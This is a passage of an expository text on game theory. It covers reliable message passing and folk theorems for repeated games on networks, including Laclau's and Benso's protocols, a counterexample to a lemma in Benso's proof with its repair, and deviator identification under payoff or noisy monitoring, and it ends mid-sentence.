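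On longer rings the next player to be informed may hear only one of S's two neighbours, so this shortcut is not available. S is also unusually dangerous there, because it hears the keys of both its neighbours and could discredit both sides of the ring at once. The appendix to *Robust Communication on Networks* has a rule to prevent this. S addresses its accusations to both neighbours jointly, so each of them knows when S has accused it. Suppose S has accused A1 of lying in round 7 and now accuses B1 of lying in the same round. At most one player lies per round, so A1 knows that S is misbehaving. A1 then passes on the accusation against B1 with a random number in place of the key, and the players further along find that the key does not match.

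If S has not accused A1 of lying in that round, A1 passes on the accusation against B1 unchanged. Anyone who has failed to pass on an accusation must pass it on at the next opportunity, so a player can delay an accusation only by misbehaving repeatedly.

### Why the go-betweens follow the protocol

R learns the message whatever any one go-between does, so a go-between gains nothing by lying, however much they care about what R does with it. They gain nothing by telling the truth either, so the equilibrium relies on indifferent players following their prescribed strategies. The advantage is that Laclau and colleagues need no assumption about what the go-betweens want. As in Benso's game, it is enough for a go-between to believe that at most one player lied in each past round.

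If a go-between sees evidence that two players lied in the same round, the protocol's guarantees no longer apply. Laclau and colleagues then have the go-between start again as though the message were blank. They specify that it believes everyone else on its side of the ring is doing the same, while the players on the other side noticed nothing and are carrying on. If so, R will get a blank from this side and the true message from the other, and will act on the true one. The go-between therefore again expects its own choice to make no difference. This belief may well be wrong, as with Nava and Piccione's waves of defection.

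### Doing without a mediator

Go-betweens can even improve on direct conversation. In an example by Farrell that Laclau and colleagues use, S knows which of two equally likely situations holds, and R chooses between three actions. The payoffs are those of S and R, in that order:

| Situation | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

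If S and R talk directly, R chooses b in every equilibrium. S can't credibly reveal the situation, because R would choose c if it knew it was situation 2, so S would rather claim it was situation 1. When R chooses b, its average payoff is 2, and S gets 0 in situation 1 and 2 in situation 2. A trusted mediator could do better by recommending b in situation 2, and a or b with equal probability in situation 1. Both players would follow the plan, which would raise S's payoff in situation 1 from 0 to 1 and R's average payoff from 2 to 2.25.

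On the ring of four, the players can do the mediator's job themselves. S tells A and B the situation but not R. S and A then each draw a random number between 0 and 1 at the same moment, and the protocol ensures that S, A and B all learn both numbers. The three add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In situation 1 they recommend *a* if the result is below one half and *b* otherwise. Neither S nor A can bias the draw, because adding any number to a uniformly random one and keeping the fractional part gives a uniformly random result. S, A and B then each send R the recommendation, using three copies of the protocol in parallel, and R follows the majority. This works on any network with two disjoint paths between S and R.

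### Private, public and subset messages

The protocol would fail if players could send only private messages, because A could send "yes" to S and "no" to R in the same round. S would then have no reason to complain, and even if it did, A could have given it a different key from the one it gave R. With private messages, the two paths of the ring are therefore not enough, and a third is necessary.

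Public messages prevent this, but they also destroy the secrecy that the keys depend on. Franklin and Wright found that on separate paths, a liar loses more by having to tell both neighbours the same thing than they gain by overhearing others. On the ring of four, each go-between has only S and R as neighbours, so the protocol already uses public messages there.

The protocol fails if we add a link between A and B. Every public message from A now reaches B as well, so B knows A's keys and can invent an accusation that quotes them correctly. Renault and Tomala's theorem for general networks implies that no other protocol using public messages can reliably get a message from S to R on this network, even if the same player lies throughout. The reason is that A and B now hear everything S hears. Suppose S says "yes" and A wants R to believe "no". A can simulate the conversation that would have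 followed if S had said "no", and send R the messages it would have sent in that conversation. B reports the real conversation. R can't tell which of them is lying, because it would hear exactly the same messages if S had said "no" and B were the liar.

Subset messages solve the problem, since A can send its key to S and R and leave B out.

| Messages that players can send | Ring of four | Ring of four with a link between A and B |
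|---|---|---|
| Private only | R can't rely on the report | R can't rely on the report |
| Public only | R learns the message | R can't rely on the report |
| To any subset of neighbours | R learns the message | R learns the message |

Adding a link can therefore do harm when all messages are public, even though the network stays 2-connected. It does no harm when players can send messages to a subset of their neighbours, because they can ignore the extra link.

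Laclau and colleagues point out that subset messages are common in practice, for example in meetings and group chats, where participants know who else is there. A key can be a number or anything else that the people in the room know and outsiders could learn only from one of them, such as the colour of the chair's tie. Laclau and Benso both use keys of this kind in repeated games on networks.

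## The folk theorem when messages go only to neighbours

The protocols of the last section carry one message from S to R. In a repeated game, the message is that somebody has cheated, and it must reach everybody because the players have to start punishing in the same period. The cheat's neighbours send the message, but on a ring of five or more players, only the cheat hears directly from both of them.

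The network must be 2-connected, since a player whose removal would disconnect it could otherwise hide a defection or invent one. Renault and Tomala showed that this condition is also sufficient for the folk theorem in Nash equilibrium without discounting, where only one player lies. Laclau's 2012 manuscript studied the harder case, with discounting and with strategies that stay optimal when a different player misbehaves in each period. She proved the folk theorem for four players and left most larger networks open. In July 2025 Benso stated the theorem for every 2-connected network.

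### Five rounds on the ring of four

Suppose the ring is 1–2–3–4–1 and player 1 departs from the agreed moves. Players 2 and 4 see this, but player 3 doesn't. Everyone keeps to the agreed moves for five more periods while the news spreads. In each of these periods, players 1, 2 and 4 send their neighbours the name of the cheat, the number of periods since the offence, and a fresh key. Because each message dates the offence, reports about different periods can overlap without confusion.

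Player 1 has to confess and also do the job that S did in the last section. If one neighbour fails to report the offence in round 1, player 1 announces that neighbour's key from round 1, and the second neighbour should repeat it to player 3 in round 3. If the second neighbour doesn't, player 1 announces the second neighbour's key from round 3, and the first neighbour should repeat it in round 5.

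Player 3 works out what happened as follows:

1. If players 2 and 4 say the same thing in any one round, it is true, because only one of them can be lying in that round.
2. If one of them sends something the rules don't allow, player 3 believes what the other said in that round.
3. Otherwise, if one of them quotes the other's correct key from some round, player 3 believes what the quoting player said in that round.

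In the following run, players 2 and 4 take turns to misbehave and never agree:

| Round | Who misbehaves | Player 2 tells player 3 | Player 4 tells player 3 | Player 1 announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | Nothing happened | Player 1 cheated | – |
| 2 | Player 2 | Nothing happened | Player 1 cheated | Player 2's key from round 1 |
| 3 | Player 4 | Player 1 cheated | Nothing happened | – |
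| 4 | Player 4 | Player 1 cheated | Nothing happened | Player 4's key from round 3 |
| 5 | Player 2 | Nothing happened | Player 1 cheated, with player 2's key from round 1 | – |

In round 5 player 4 quotes the key that it should have passed on in round 3, so player 3 believes what player 4 said in round 1. If player 4 had misbehaved in round 5 instead, player 2 would have quoted player 4's key from round 3, and player 3 would have believed what player 2 said in that round. Only one player can misbehave in round 5, so one of the two quotations always arrives.

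The other players can rely on even a cheat to help expose its accusers' lies. If player 1 breaks the rules in some round, players 2 and 4 both follow them in that round, and player 3 hears the same name from both. Player 1 can't prevent this by refusing to help, so it has no reason to refuse.

The same reasoning protects player 1 from a false accusation. If player 2 invents an offence, player 3 would believe it only on hearing player 4's key from player 2, who could get that key only from player 1. In a round in which player 1 gave it away, players 2 and 4 would both say that nothing had happened, which would settle the matter.

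Lies carry no penalty in this construction, so the keys must be drawn from a continuous range. If player 2 had any chance of guessing player 4's key, it would try whenever it could gain from misleading player 3, because it would lose nothing by guessing wrong.

Once all four know who cheated, they follow the three-phase strategy of punishment and reward. A punisher who has to randomise could choose its next move early and reveal it to the punished player, who could then play the best reply. Laclau therefore adds a rule that the punished player must repeat one fixed action, which makes the tip-off useless.

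### When the two witnesses hear each other

The only other 2-connected network of four players, besides the complete network where everyone sees everything, is the ring with a link between players 2 and 4. Messages in Laclau's model are public, and the last section showed that no protocol with public messages can reliably get a report from player 1's side to player 3 on this network.

The folk theorem still holds there, because the players can deter lying. Players 2 and 4 are now neighbours of everyone, so everyone hears both of their reports, as with public announcements. If the reports conflict, all the players slightly lower the later payoffs of both players 2 and 4, with the same safeguards against lies during a punishment as in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's scheme.

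Here a finite set of messages is enough, because lying can now lower the liar's payoff. But the result requires a stronger condition on payoffs: the players must be able to lower the payoffs of two chosen players at once. The condition of Abreu, Dutta and Smith, which gives each player a payoff list that it likes least, does not guarantee this.

The method fails on the plain ring. Player 2 doesn't hear player 4, so it can't tell whether their reports conflicted. Players 1 and 3 could tell player 2, but their accounts might conflict too, which would raise the same problem again.

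### Enough witnesses for a vote

With more neighbours, the players need neither keys nor penalties for lying. Laclau considers seven or more players around a circle, each linked to the nearest three on either side. In a circle of twelve, if player 1 cheats, players 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 see it. Player 5 hears from players 2, 3 and 4, at most one of whom lies in any round, so at least two name player 1. Player 5 believes any name that two neighbours give in the same round. If everyone who knows keeps repeating the name, player 6 can learn it from players 3, 4 and 5, and so on around the circle.

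A false name can't start to spread, because two neighbours would have to invent it in the same round. Voting works here because the players vote at every step, so an error in one round isn't passed on. It failed on the three separate paths of the last section because R counted votes only at the end, after a different player could have corrupted each path in a different round.

Some networks need fewer than three links on each side. In another of Laclau's examples, with six players, players 2, 4 and 6 all see player 1 and can talk to players 3 and 5, so one vote is enough to inform everybody. But voting can't work on a ring of any length, because each player has only two neighbours.

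### What goes wrong on the ring of five

Laclau conjectured that the folk theorem holds on every ring, but her five-round protocol doesn't carry over to the ring 1–2–3–4–5–1. When player 1 cheats, players 2 and 5 see it. Player 3 hears player 2 directly but depends on player 4 to relay what player 5 said.

Suppose player 2 tells player 3 that player 1 cheated, and a complaint that player 2 lied then arrives through player 4, containing player 2's correct key. Player 2 may have made up the accusation, and player 1 rightly complained. Or player 1 may have cheated, but given player 2's key to player 5 as if player 2 had lied.

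On the ring of four, player 3 could rule out the second story. If player 1 complains falsely in some round, both witnesses are honest in that round, and player 3 hears them agree. On the ring of five, player 3 can't hear them agree. If player 4 says that player 5 reported nothing, that may be true or player 4 may be lying. The key proves only that one of player 2's neighbours gave it away, and that neighbour may be the cheat.

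### Benso's strategy

Benso's solution allows subset messages and lets player 3 wait instead of choosing between the two stories. If player 1 keeps complaining falsely about player 2, player 3 disregards player 2's reports for now. Player 5's reports reach player 4 without any complaint, so player 4 learns the truth. In the next reporting phase, player 4 passes it on to player 3, and player 5 vouches for it. Player 1's only neighbours are players 2 and 5, so it never receives player 4's keys and can't discredit player 4 in the same way.

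The strategy has four phases:

1. The players follow a timetable of moves that gives the target payoffs, and send messages with keys all the time.
2. If player $k$ deviates in period $t_0$, the news spreads for $L$ periods, while everyone keeps to the timetable. $L$ is long enough for everybody to have learnt who deviated and when.
3. From period $t_0+L+1$, everyone holds player $k$ to its minmax payoff for $T$ periods.
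4. The punishers receive a small bonus $\rho$ in every later period. Before that starts, the players spend another $L$ periods telling each other which moves they saw during the punishment, so that they can adjust the rewards of punishers who had to randomise.

The date of the offence determines the date of the punishment, so a player who learns of the offence early doesn't need to know who else has learnt of it.

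In phase 2 the players use the blocks and the learning rule from the last section. Let $n'$ be at least the length of the longest cycle in the network. A block lasts $2n'-3$ periods, which is 5 on the ring of four and 7 on the ring of five. A player who doesn't know of the offence believes a neighbour who has reported it $n'-1$ times in a block, unless by the last of these reports another neighbour has quoted the correct key from the first.

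A player who receives an accusation against someone who isn't their neighbour passes it on in the next period, or in the period after that if they fail to do so.

If player $j$ falsely announces that its neighbour $i$ has deviated, any common neighbour of the two treats the announcement as a lie by $j$ and sends out $j$'s key. On a ring of four or more players, $i$ and $j$ have no common neighbour, so $i$ must expose $j$. The other neighbours of $j$ act as if they knew nothing, and the learning rule leads them to reject the accusation.

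Benso proves two lemmas for histories in which at most one player misbehaves in each period. The first is that nobody comes to believe in an offence that didn't happen, for the same reason that R never accepted a false message in the last section. The second is that in every block, at least one more player on a cycle containing the deviator learns the truth. By Whitney's theorem, every player on a 2-connected network lies on such a cycle, so the news reaches everybody.

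If both lemmas hold, a lie has no effect on what anyone does later. A player who believes that at most one player has misbehaved at a time therefore gains nothing by lying, whatever else they believe about the past. The strategies then only need to deter deviations in moves.

### What a deviation costs when the news is slow

Let $v_k$ be player $k$'s payoff per period on the agreed path, $v'_k$ its lower payoff after a punishment, and $\bar v_k$ the most it can earn in one period. A player who deviates once earns at most $\bar v_k$, then $v_k$ for the $L$ periods during which the news travels, then 0 for $T$ periods, and $v'_k$ from then on. Benso shows that this doesn't pay if

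$$\bar v_k-v_k\;<\;\delta^{L+1}\,\frac{1-\delta^{T}}{1-\delta}\,v'_k .$$

The left side is the gain from deviating, and the right side is the value of $T$ periods at $v'_k$ that begin $L+1$ periods later. As $\delta$ goes to 1, the right side approaches $Tv'_k$, so a large enough $T$ deters a patient player, however slowly news travels.

Suppose the payoff is 1 on the path, 0.9 after punishment, and 2 from the best deviation. Benso chooses $T$ so that $(1+T)\times0.9$ exceeds 2, which takes two periods of punishment. The inequality becomes $1<0.9\,\delta^{L+1}(1+\delta)$.

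This test is cautious because it leaves out the deviator's continuing loss from earning 0.9 instead of 1 forever. With that loss included, a single deviation is unprofitable if $1-\delta<\delta^{L+1}(1-0.9\,\delta^2)$. The table gives the lowest discount factor that passes each test. The reporting times are those from the last section for rings of four, six and ten players, and a time of 0 means that everyone sees everything.

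| Reporting time $L$ | Benso's inequality | Counting all later losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| 6 | 0.925 | 0.877 |
| 28 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| 120 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

Punishers need patience too. Suppose a punisher's payoff is −1 in each period it punishes, and it receives a bonus of 0.05 per period afterwards. If it refuses to punish and takes 2 instead, it gains 3 immediately, and it is punished and loses the bonus only after the news has spread. On the ring of four, where the reporting time is 6, refusing becomes unprofitable at a discount factor of about 0.973, so in this example the punisher needs more patience than the original deviator. With a reporting time of 120, the punisher needs a discount factor of about 0.992, which is below the 0.995 that Benso's inequality requires for the original deviator.

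A player who has just deviated may also be tempted to deviate again during the $L$ periods before its punishment starts, a case Benso's proof does not cover. In the example, a second deviation gains the player another 1 immediately. If the two periods of punishment merely restart from the later deviation, the whole punishment becomes one period longer, which reduces the player's payoff by at most 0.9. The player therefore gains from a second deviation, and from a third. A longer $T$ doesn't help, because each further deviation still adds only one period.

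Adding two more periods of punishment for each deviation solves this problem. A patient player then loses close to 1.8 from a second deviation. The players have the information to do this because each report is dated.

### A cheat who discredits both witnesses

Benso's second lemma, that someone new learns the truth in every block, fails under the rules as written in the July 2025 paper, and the ring of four is a counterexample.

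Player 1 has cheated, and no other player misbehaves. Players 2 and 4 report the cheating honestly in every period, and player 3 needs three copies of a report within a block of five periods. In each period, player 1 announces both neighbours' keys from the previous period, as though both had just lied. Players 2 and 4 aren't neighbours, so the rules require each to pass on any accusation against the other.

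Call player 2's keys $a_1,a_2,\dots$ and player 4's keys $b_1,b_2,\dots$:

| Period of the block | Player 1 announces | Player 2 sends player 3 | Player 4 sends player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Report, $a_1$ | Report, $b_1$ |
| 2 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | Report, $a_2$ | Report, $b_2$ |
| 3 | $a_2$, $b_2$ | Report, $a_3$; quotes $b_1$ | Report, $b_3$; quotes $a_1$ |
| 4 | $a_3$, $b_3$ | Report, $a_4$; quotes $b_2$ | Report, $b_4$; quotes $a_2$ |
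| 5 | – | Report, $a_5$; quotes $b_3$ | Report, $b_5$; quotes $a_3$ |

If player 3 starts counting player 2's reports in period 1, the third copy arrives in period 3, along with $a_1$ from player 4. If it starts in period 2 or 3, the third copy again arrives together with the key that discredits the first copy. The same happens to player 4's reports. In one block, player 3 hears ten true reports from two honest players, and the rule makes it reject them all. Player 1 can repeat this in every later block, so player 3 never learns who cheated.

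The proof miscounts lies. According to the proof, as in the last section, blocking the news on both sides of the ring takes more periods of misbehaviour than a block contains. This count assumes that the players behind the last informed player on each side are different people. In the first block they are both the deviator, player 1, so the same three periods of misbehaviour count towards both sides, and they fit within the block's five periods.

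Whether player 1 gains from cheating depends on the game. In the team game, players 2 and 4 start shirking when the reporting time ends, while player 3 goes on working, which they take for a refusal to punish. Player 3 sees both its neighbours shirk in the same period, which no single player's deviation can explain. Under Benso's strategy, it then takes the action with the highest payoff for itself in the one-shot game and sends no more messages. In the team game that action is shirking, so player 1 still does badly. In another game, player 3's action might benefit player 1 enough to make cheating worthwhile, and the proof can't rule this out.

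This leaves a step of the proof missing but doesn't refute the theorem, and on the ring of four the step is easy to restore. Laclau's rule that player 3 believes whatever players 2 and 4 both say in the same round defeats the attack, since players 2 and 4 agree in every round in which player 1 misbehaves. Laclau and colleagues use the same rule in their six-round protocol. Adding it to Benso's learning rule restores the second lemma on this network. If player 1 misbehaves in any round, players 2 and 4 agree in that round. If player 1 never misbehaves, nobody can discredit an honest report, and either player 2 or player 4 sends at least three honest reports. The first lemma still holds, because two neighbours can't tell the same lie in a round with only one liar.

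In the sender's game, everybody knows that S speaks in round 1, so a blank message after that means only that a player hasn't yet learnt what S said. In the repeated game, however, an offence may occur in any period or none, and a player who hasn't heard of one doesn't know that a block has begun. Because reports are dated, player 3 can apply the rule separately to each period that anybody complains about. Player 3 takes silence about a period to mean that no offence occurred in it.

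On longer rings only the cheat hears both witnesses, so player 3's shortcut isn't available and the attack works as before. On the ring of five, player 1 can discredit players 2 and 5 with players 3 and 4 by giving away both keys in every period. Laclau's five-ring problem then arises on both sides at once.

The rule for a misbehaving sender, also described in the last section, fixes this. The players ignore any accusation from the cheat that is not addressed to both neighbours jointly. If the cheat accuses both neighbours in the same round of lying, each passes on a random number in place of the other's key. If it makes the two accusations in different periods, only the earlier one gets through with a true key.

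The cheat can therefore discredit at most one witness for the first period of a block. The other witness's reports remain credible from that period onward, so the next player on that witness's side of the ring learns of the cheating. This stops a cheat who acts alone on a ring of any length.

A full proof must also cover blocks in which the cheat and the two witnesses take turns to misbehave. The count of lies in the last section doesn't settle this, because it too treats the two players behind the informed ones as different. That is harmless if S behaves after round 1, as it does under the definition of reliability in the slides by Laclau and colleagues, which lets only the go-betweens misbehave. In a repeated game, however, the player in S's position has just cheated and may misbehave again.

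The folk theorem is better established for some networks than for others. For four players there is a complete argument, but it is in a manuscript that Laclau labelled preliminary. For her densely linked circles, the proof relies on a vote. For the other 2-connected networks, the theorem depends on Benso's proof, whose second lemma needs this repair and a new count.

### One deviator at a time

All these results assume that at most one player deviates in any period. For Nash equilibrium, this assumption is without loss of generality. For perfect Bayesian equilibrium, it restricts beliefs. Whenever a player's observations can be explained by at most one player deviating in each period, the player believes such an explanation.

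Sometimes there is no such explanation, as when player 3 saw both neighbours shirk at once. Benso has the player take its best one-shot action from then on, and Laclau has it play its part in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Both choices make sense if everyone else has also stopped cooperating. But on a network the others may have noticed nothing, and a player who believes they are still cooperating might prefer to cooperate too. These strategies are optimal after every history only if we also assume that such a player believes the others have stopped cooperating.

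The assumption also excludes collusion. In the team game, once player 1 has shirked, players 2 and 4 would both do better if both kept quiet. They would keep earning 5 per period, whereas reporting the offence would give them 0 for one period and 4.5 per period afterwards. Player 3 would hear the same thing from both and believe it.

Benso suggests studying equilibria that deter certain coalitions as well as single players, using a definition by Rida Laraki. The proposed coalitions are the sets of each player's neighbours. That would be a demanding standard on any network that isn't complete. Only a player's neighbours observe its actions, so if they all agree to hide an offence, no protocol can reveal it to the other players, however many links the network has. The players' strategies would have to make silence unprofitable for the neighbours as a group.

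Benso also conjectures that the protocol could cope with $k$ deviators in each period if the network were $2k$-connected, meaning that at least $2k$ players must be removed to disconnect it. When machines send private messages and $f$ of them are faulty, the network must be $(2f+1)$-connected, a result that *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2021) attributes to Dolev. The connectivity in Benso's conjecture is one lower for the same number of deviators, the same reduction that sending messages to a group of neighbours gave in the last section for a single liar.

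A simple count makes the conjecture plausible, at least where the reports begin. With two deviators per period and a 4-connected network, at least four neighbours see any offence. If two of them lie, the vote is at worst tied, and the accused is honest in that period and can expose the liars. If the accused misbehaves, at most one witness lies, and at least three others outvote it. The count does not show whether reports would stay reliable along a long path when the two liars can change from period to period, and Benso offers no proof.

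Even if the conjecture is true, few networks would meet its condition. Nine players would need every possible link to cope with four deviators per period, and no network of nine could cope with five.

The players must also know the network. To decide how many copies of a report to wait for, they need an upper bound on the length of the longest cycle. To send keys to the right people, they need to know which of their neighbours lie on a cycle with them. This is trivial on a ring. On a network with many overlapping cycles, a player must send the messages for each cycle only to its two neighbours on that cycle, because anyone else who heard its keys could use them to discredit it, as player 4 could once it was linked to player 2. Tomala's players need to know only who their own neighbours are, but Laclau notes that Tomala's results do not impose sequential rationality.

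## When players see payoffs or noisy signals instead of moves

Benso's protocol begins with witnesses who saw the offence, but often there are none. For example, a shop may notice that its revenue has fallen without knowing which rival cut its prices.

In the team of four, this does no harm. When payoffs drop, everybody learns at once that somebody shirked, and all can shirk from the next period on without knowing who it was. In other games the right punishment depends on who cheated, and the players must work that out from their payoffs and from what others tell them.

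Laclau studies games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own move and its neighbours' moves. She also assumes that payoffs are *sensitive*, meaning that a player's payoff changes if one neighbour changes its move and nobody else does. The prisoner's dilemma between neighbours has this property. A player can therefore always tell that some neighbour has deviated from an agreed move, though not which one.

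### Clearing suspects through neighbours

In *A folk theorem for repeated games played on a network* (Laclau 2012), players exchange private messages with their neighbours. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the network for a folk theorem to hold in Nash equilibrium.

The players can find the player who deviated by clearing everyone else. A player whose payoff has changed knows that all its non-neighbours are innocent, and a player whose payoff has not changed knows that all its neighbours are. Each player tells its neighbours whom it can clear, and they pass the names on. Players believe all these claims except a player's claim that it is innocent.

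This is safe if there is only one deviator. When player 3 clears player 4, player 4 must be innocent, either because player 3 is honest or because player 3 is the deviator. The deviator can refuse to clear the other players, but none of them will clear the deviator.

Suppose six players form two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, joined by the links 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. If player 2 deviates, player 1's payoff changes, so player 1 suspects its neighbours 2, 3 and 4.

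- Player 3's payoff has changed too. Player 4 is not its neighbour, so player 3 clears player 4 and tells player 1.
- Player 6's payoff has not changed. Player 3 is its neighbour, so player 6 clears player 3 and tells player 4, who tells player 1 a round later.

Only player 2 is left as the possible deviator. Players 3 and 5 identify it in the same way. Player 2's three neighbours are the only ones who can punish it, since nobody else affects its payoff. When they change their moves, other players' payoffs also change, which may cause false alarms. These don't matter in a Nash equilibrium, so long as the three neighbours keep punishing player 2.

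Laclau (2010), in *Jeux répétés en réseaux, communication et Folk Théorème*, had already stated a network condition for players who do not discount. For every player $i$ and any two of its neighbours $j$ and $k$, there must be a player $l$ who

- is a neighbour of exactly one of $j$ and $k$, and
- has a route to $i$ that passes through neither of them.

Player $l$'s report lets player $i$ tell which of the two suspects, $j$ or $k$, deviated. The report must reach $i$ by a route that avoids both suspects, because either would corrupt it. If every route went through $j$ or $k$, player $j$ could deviate and pass on what an honest $j$ would have passed on had $k$ deviated. Player $i$ would then hear each suspect relay evidence against the other, whichever of them had deviated.

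A player with exactly two neighbours can never meet this condition, because everything they hear comes through one of the two suspects. No ring therefore meets it, however long. Every ring does meet the corresponding condition in Renault and Tomala's game, where players see their neighbours' moves.

### Two players with the same neighbours

Laclau (2014) let players send messages to everyone, publicly or privately. This removes the need for a safe route, but a witness is still necessary, as a game on the line 1–2–3 shows.

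In each period player 2 favours one of its two neighbours, players 1 and 3. The favoured neighbour earns 2 if it plays C and 6 if it plays D, while the other earns 0. Player 2 earns 1 if its neighbours make the same move and 0 if they don't. If both neighbours always play C and player 2 favours them in turn, everyone averages 1, which is above the minmax payoff of 0.

Now suppose player 1 secretly tosses a coin in each period to choose between C and D. Player 2's payoff is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever player 3 does. The probabilities would be the same if player 3 tossed the coin instead. Players 1 and 3 can each also send the messages they would have sent if the other were the deviator. Player 2 cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must respond to both in the same way.

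Let $p$ be the discounted share of favours that player 1 then receives. A favoured player who tosses coins averages 4, so player 1 would earn $4p$ by deviating, and player 3 would earn $4(1-p)$ by deviating instead. These add up to 4, but the two players earn only 2 between them in the supposed equilibrium, so at least one of them gains by deviating, at any discount factor. As in the manager game, player 2 can take favours from one suspect only by giving them to the other.

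Laclau puts the same three players on a ring of five, 1–2–3–4–5–1. If the payoffs of players 4 and 5 don't react to the moves of players 3 and 1, adding them doesn't help. But if player 5's payoff rises at all when player 1 plays D, player 5 can tell the others which of the two suspects deviated, and patient players can reach the payoff of 1 each.

### A public list of innocents

Player 5 might lie, and the strategies must be optimal even after histories in which a different player lies each time. The simple method of clearing suspects fails here because, after player 2 has deviated, another player could falsely clear player 2, and the listeners would believe the lie.

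Laclau's remedy combines the confession rule with a count. Each player publicly announces a list of innocents in every period. If its payoff was as expected, it lists itself and its neighbours. If its payoff was not as expected, it lists everyone except its neighbours. If it deviated itself, it lists everyone else. Players treat anyone who appears on at least two lists as innocent. When player 1 deviates on the ring of five, the lists are:

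| Player | What it knows | Players it lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It deviated | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Its payoff changed | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | Its payoff did not change | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Its payoff did not change | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | Its payoff changed | 2, 3, 5 |

Player 1 is on no list, and everyone else is on four. One liar can add player 1 to one list or remove another player from one, but neither changes the verdict. In general, an innocent player is on at least three lists: its own, the culprit's confession, and that of a witness who is a neighbour of either the innocent player or the culprit, but not both. After one lie, the innocent player is still on at least two. Without the confession, it might be on only two lists, and one lie could make it a suspect.

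If player 1's only neighbour is player 2, the others may again be unable to tell which of the two is at fault, even with the count, and they then punish both. Laclau has them punish both even when player 2 is clearly at fault, because player 2 might otherwise choose its offence to get the punishment it prefers.

Neighbours still can't see each other's moves during a punishment, so Laclau has all players announce their moves as they make them. Every player then checks whether its own payoff fits the moves its neighbours announced. If any player finds a mismatch, the search for a culprit starts again. Because the announcements are made at the same time as the moves, the punished player hears them too late to exploit them. The announcements also let the group adjust the later rewards of punishers who had to randomise.

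### Which networks qualify

With these strategies, Laclau proved that the folk theorem holds for all sensitive payoff functions if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. A triangle fails this condition because any two players share the third as their only other neighbour. It would pass if they counted each other, since player 1's neighbours are 2 and 3 while player 2's are 1 and 3.

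The manuscript version proves the result for perfect Bayesian equilibrium and requires $V^*$ to have full dimension. Nava describes the published result as one for sequential equilibrium. The table compares this condition with the one for private messages between neighbours:

| Network | Players with the same neighbours | Messages to everyone | Private messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle or larger complete network | Any two | Fails | Fails |
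| Ring of four | Opposite players | Fails | Fails |
| Star | Any two on the rim | Fails | Fails |
| Line of four | None | Holds | Fails |
| Ring of five or more | None | Holds | Fails |
| Two triangles joined by three links | None | Holds | Holds |

The line of four has two cut players but passes with messages to everyone, while the complete network has none and fails. More generally, a tree passes if and only if every two of its end players are at least three links apart.

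Adding a link can therefore make the folk theorem fail. On the line 1–2–3–4, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 or player 3 deviated when its payoff changes. Player 4 can, because its own payoff changes only if player 3 deviated. A link between players 1 and 4 turns the line into a ring, and player 4's payoff then changes whichever of the two deviated. Players 2 and 4 now have the same information, so neither can help the other identify the deviator. A new link adds an observer when players see moves, but when they see only payoffs, it adds another neighbour who could have caused a change.

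Laclau applies this to business partnerships in which members' pay depends on the work of their direct colleagues. Effort can be sustained whatever the details of the payoffs only if, for any two members, some third member is a direct colleague of just one of them. This condition rules out basing everyone's pay on the whole firm's output.

That conclusion concerns the worst case. For a particular game, Laclau shows that the folk theorem holds on any network if the payoffs satisfy *joint pairwise identifiability*. According to Nava, this means that players who detect a deviation among their neighbours can also find out who deviated. On the ring of four, if a deviation by player 1 lowered player 2's payoff by one unit and a deviation by player 3 lowered it by two, player 2 could identify the deviator from the size of its loss.

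For players who see only their payoffs and talk only to neighbours, Laclau left two cases open: public messages, and sequential equilibrium with discounting.

### Signals that depend on chance

In all these models a change in payoff proves that somebody deviated. A shop that has a bad week can't be sure that anyone cheated, because its customers may have stayed at home. Players who punish every bad signal will sometimes punish the innocent, but without any punishment they would gain by cheating.

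Awaya and Krishna (2019) note in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that when all players see the same noisy signal and share a public random draw, communication does not change the equilibrium payoffs. Communication becomes useful when each player has a different signal.

Olivier Compte, and independently Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for this case in 1998. Players publicly report their signals, and the group uses the reports to shift future payoffs from one player to another. Suppose the four team members stand in a ring and get an impression of how hard each neighbour works. The impression is bad 20% of the time if the neighbour works and 60% of the time if it shirks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they can pay each other money:

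- When player 2 reports a bad impression of player 1, player 1 pays 3 to player 3.
- When player 4 reports a bad impression of player 3, player 3 pays 3 to player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 by shirking, but its expected fine rises by 1.2, from 0.6 to 1.8, so it prefers to work. When players 1 and 3 both work, each pays the other 0.6 per period on average, so the mistaken fines cost the pair nothing. Players 2 and 4 can do the same with reports from players 1 and 3. No player's report affects its own payoff, so no player has a reason to lie. In the theorems, changes in later play replace the fines, so the players must be patient.

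McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) explain in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* that Kandori and Matsushima's conditions imply that, for any two players, the signals of all the other players must make it possible to detect a deviation by either and to tell which of them deviated. The game therefore needs at least three players.

On a network where players get signals only about their neighbours, this again requires each player to have two observers, as in Ben-Porath and Kahneman. If player 1's only neighbour is player 2, the signals of the players outside this pair don't depend on player 1's move. Working out which member of a pair deviated is a noisy version of Laclau's problem. It is easy if someone outside the pair is a neighbour of only one member. Otherwise the signals of their common neighbours must respond differently to the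 two members' deviations.

### When cooperation needs talk

The 1998 theorems show that communication is sufficient for cooperation among patient players, but not that it is necessary. Awaya and Krishna fix the discount factor and ask how much players could achieve without communicating.

Their answer depends on a number $\eta$, the quality of monitoring. It is the most that any one player can change the probability of any event in the other players' signals by changing its own move. If $\eta$ is 0, a player's move has no effect on the probabilities of the others' signals.

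They compare the repeated game with a *coarse correlated equilibrium* of the stage game. In such an equilibrium a mediator draws a combination of moves, possibly at random, and the players decide whether to sign up before they know the draw. Nobody gains by staying out and playing some fixed move while the others follow the plan. In an $\varepsilon$-version, nobody gains more than $\varepsilon$. Awaya and Krishna proved that without communication, every Nash equilibrium payoff of the repeated game is also a payoff of some such $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, with

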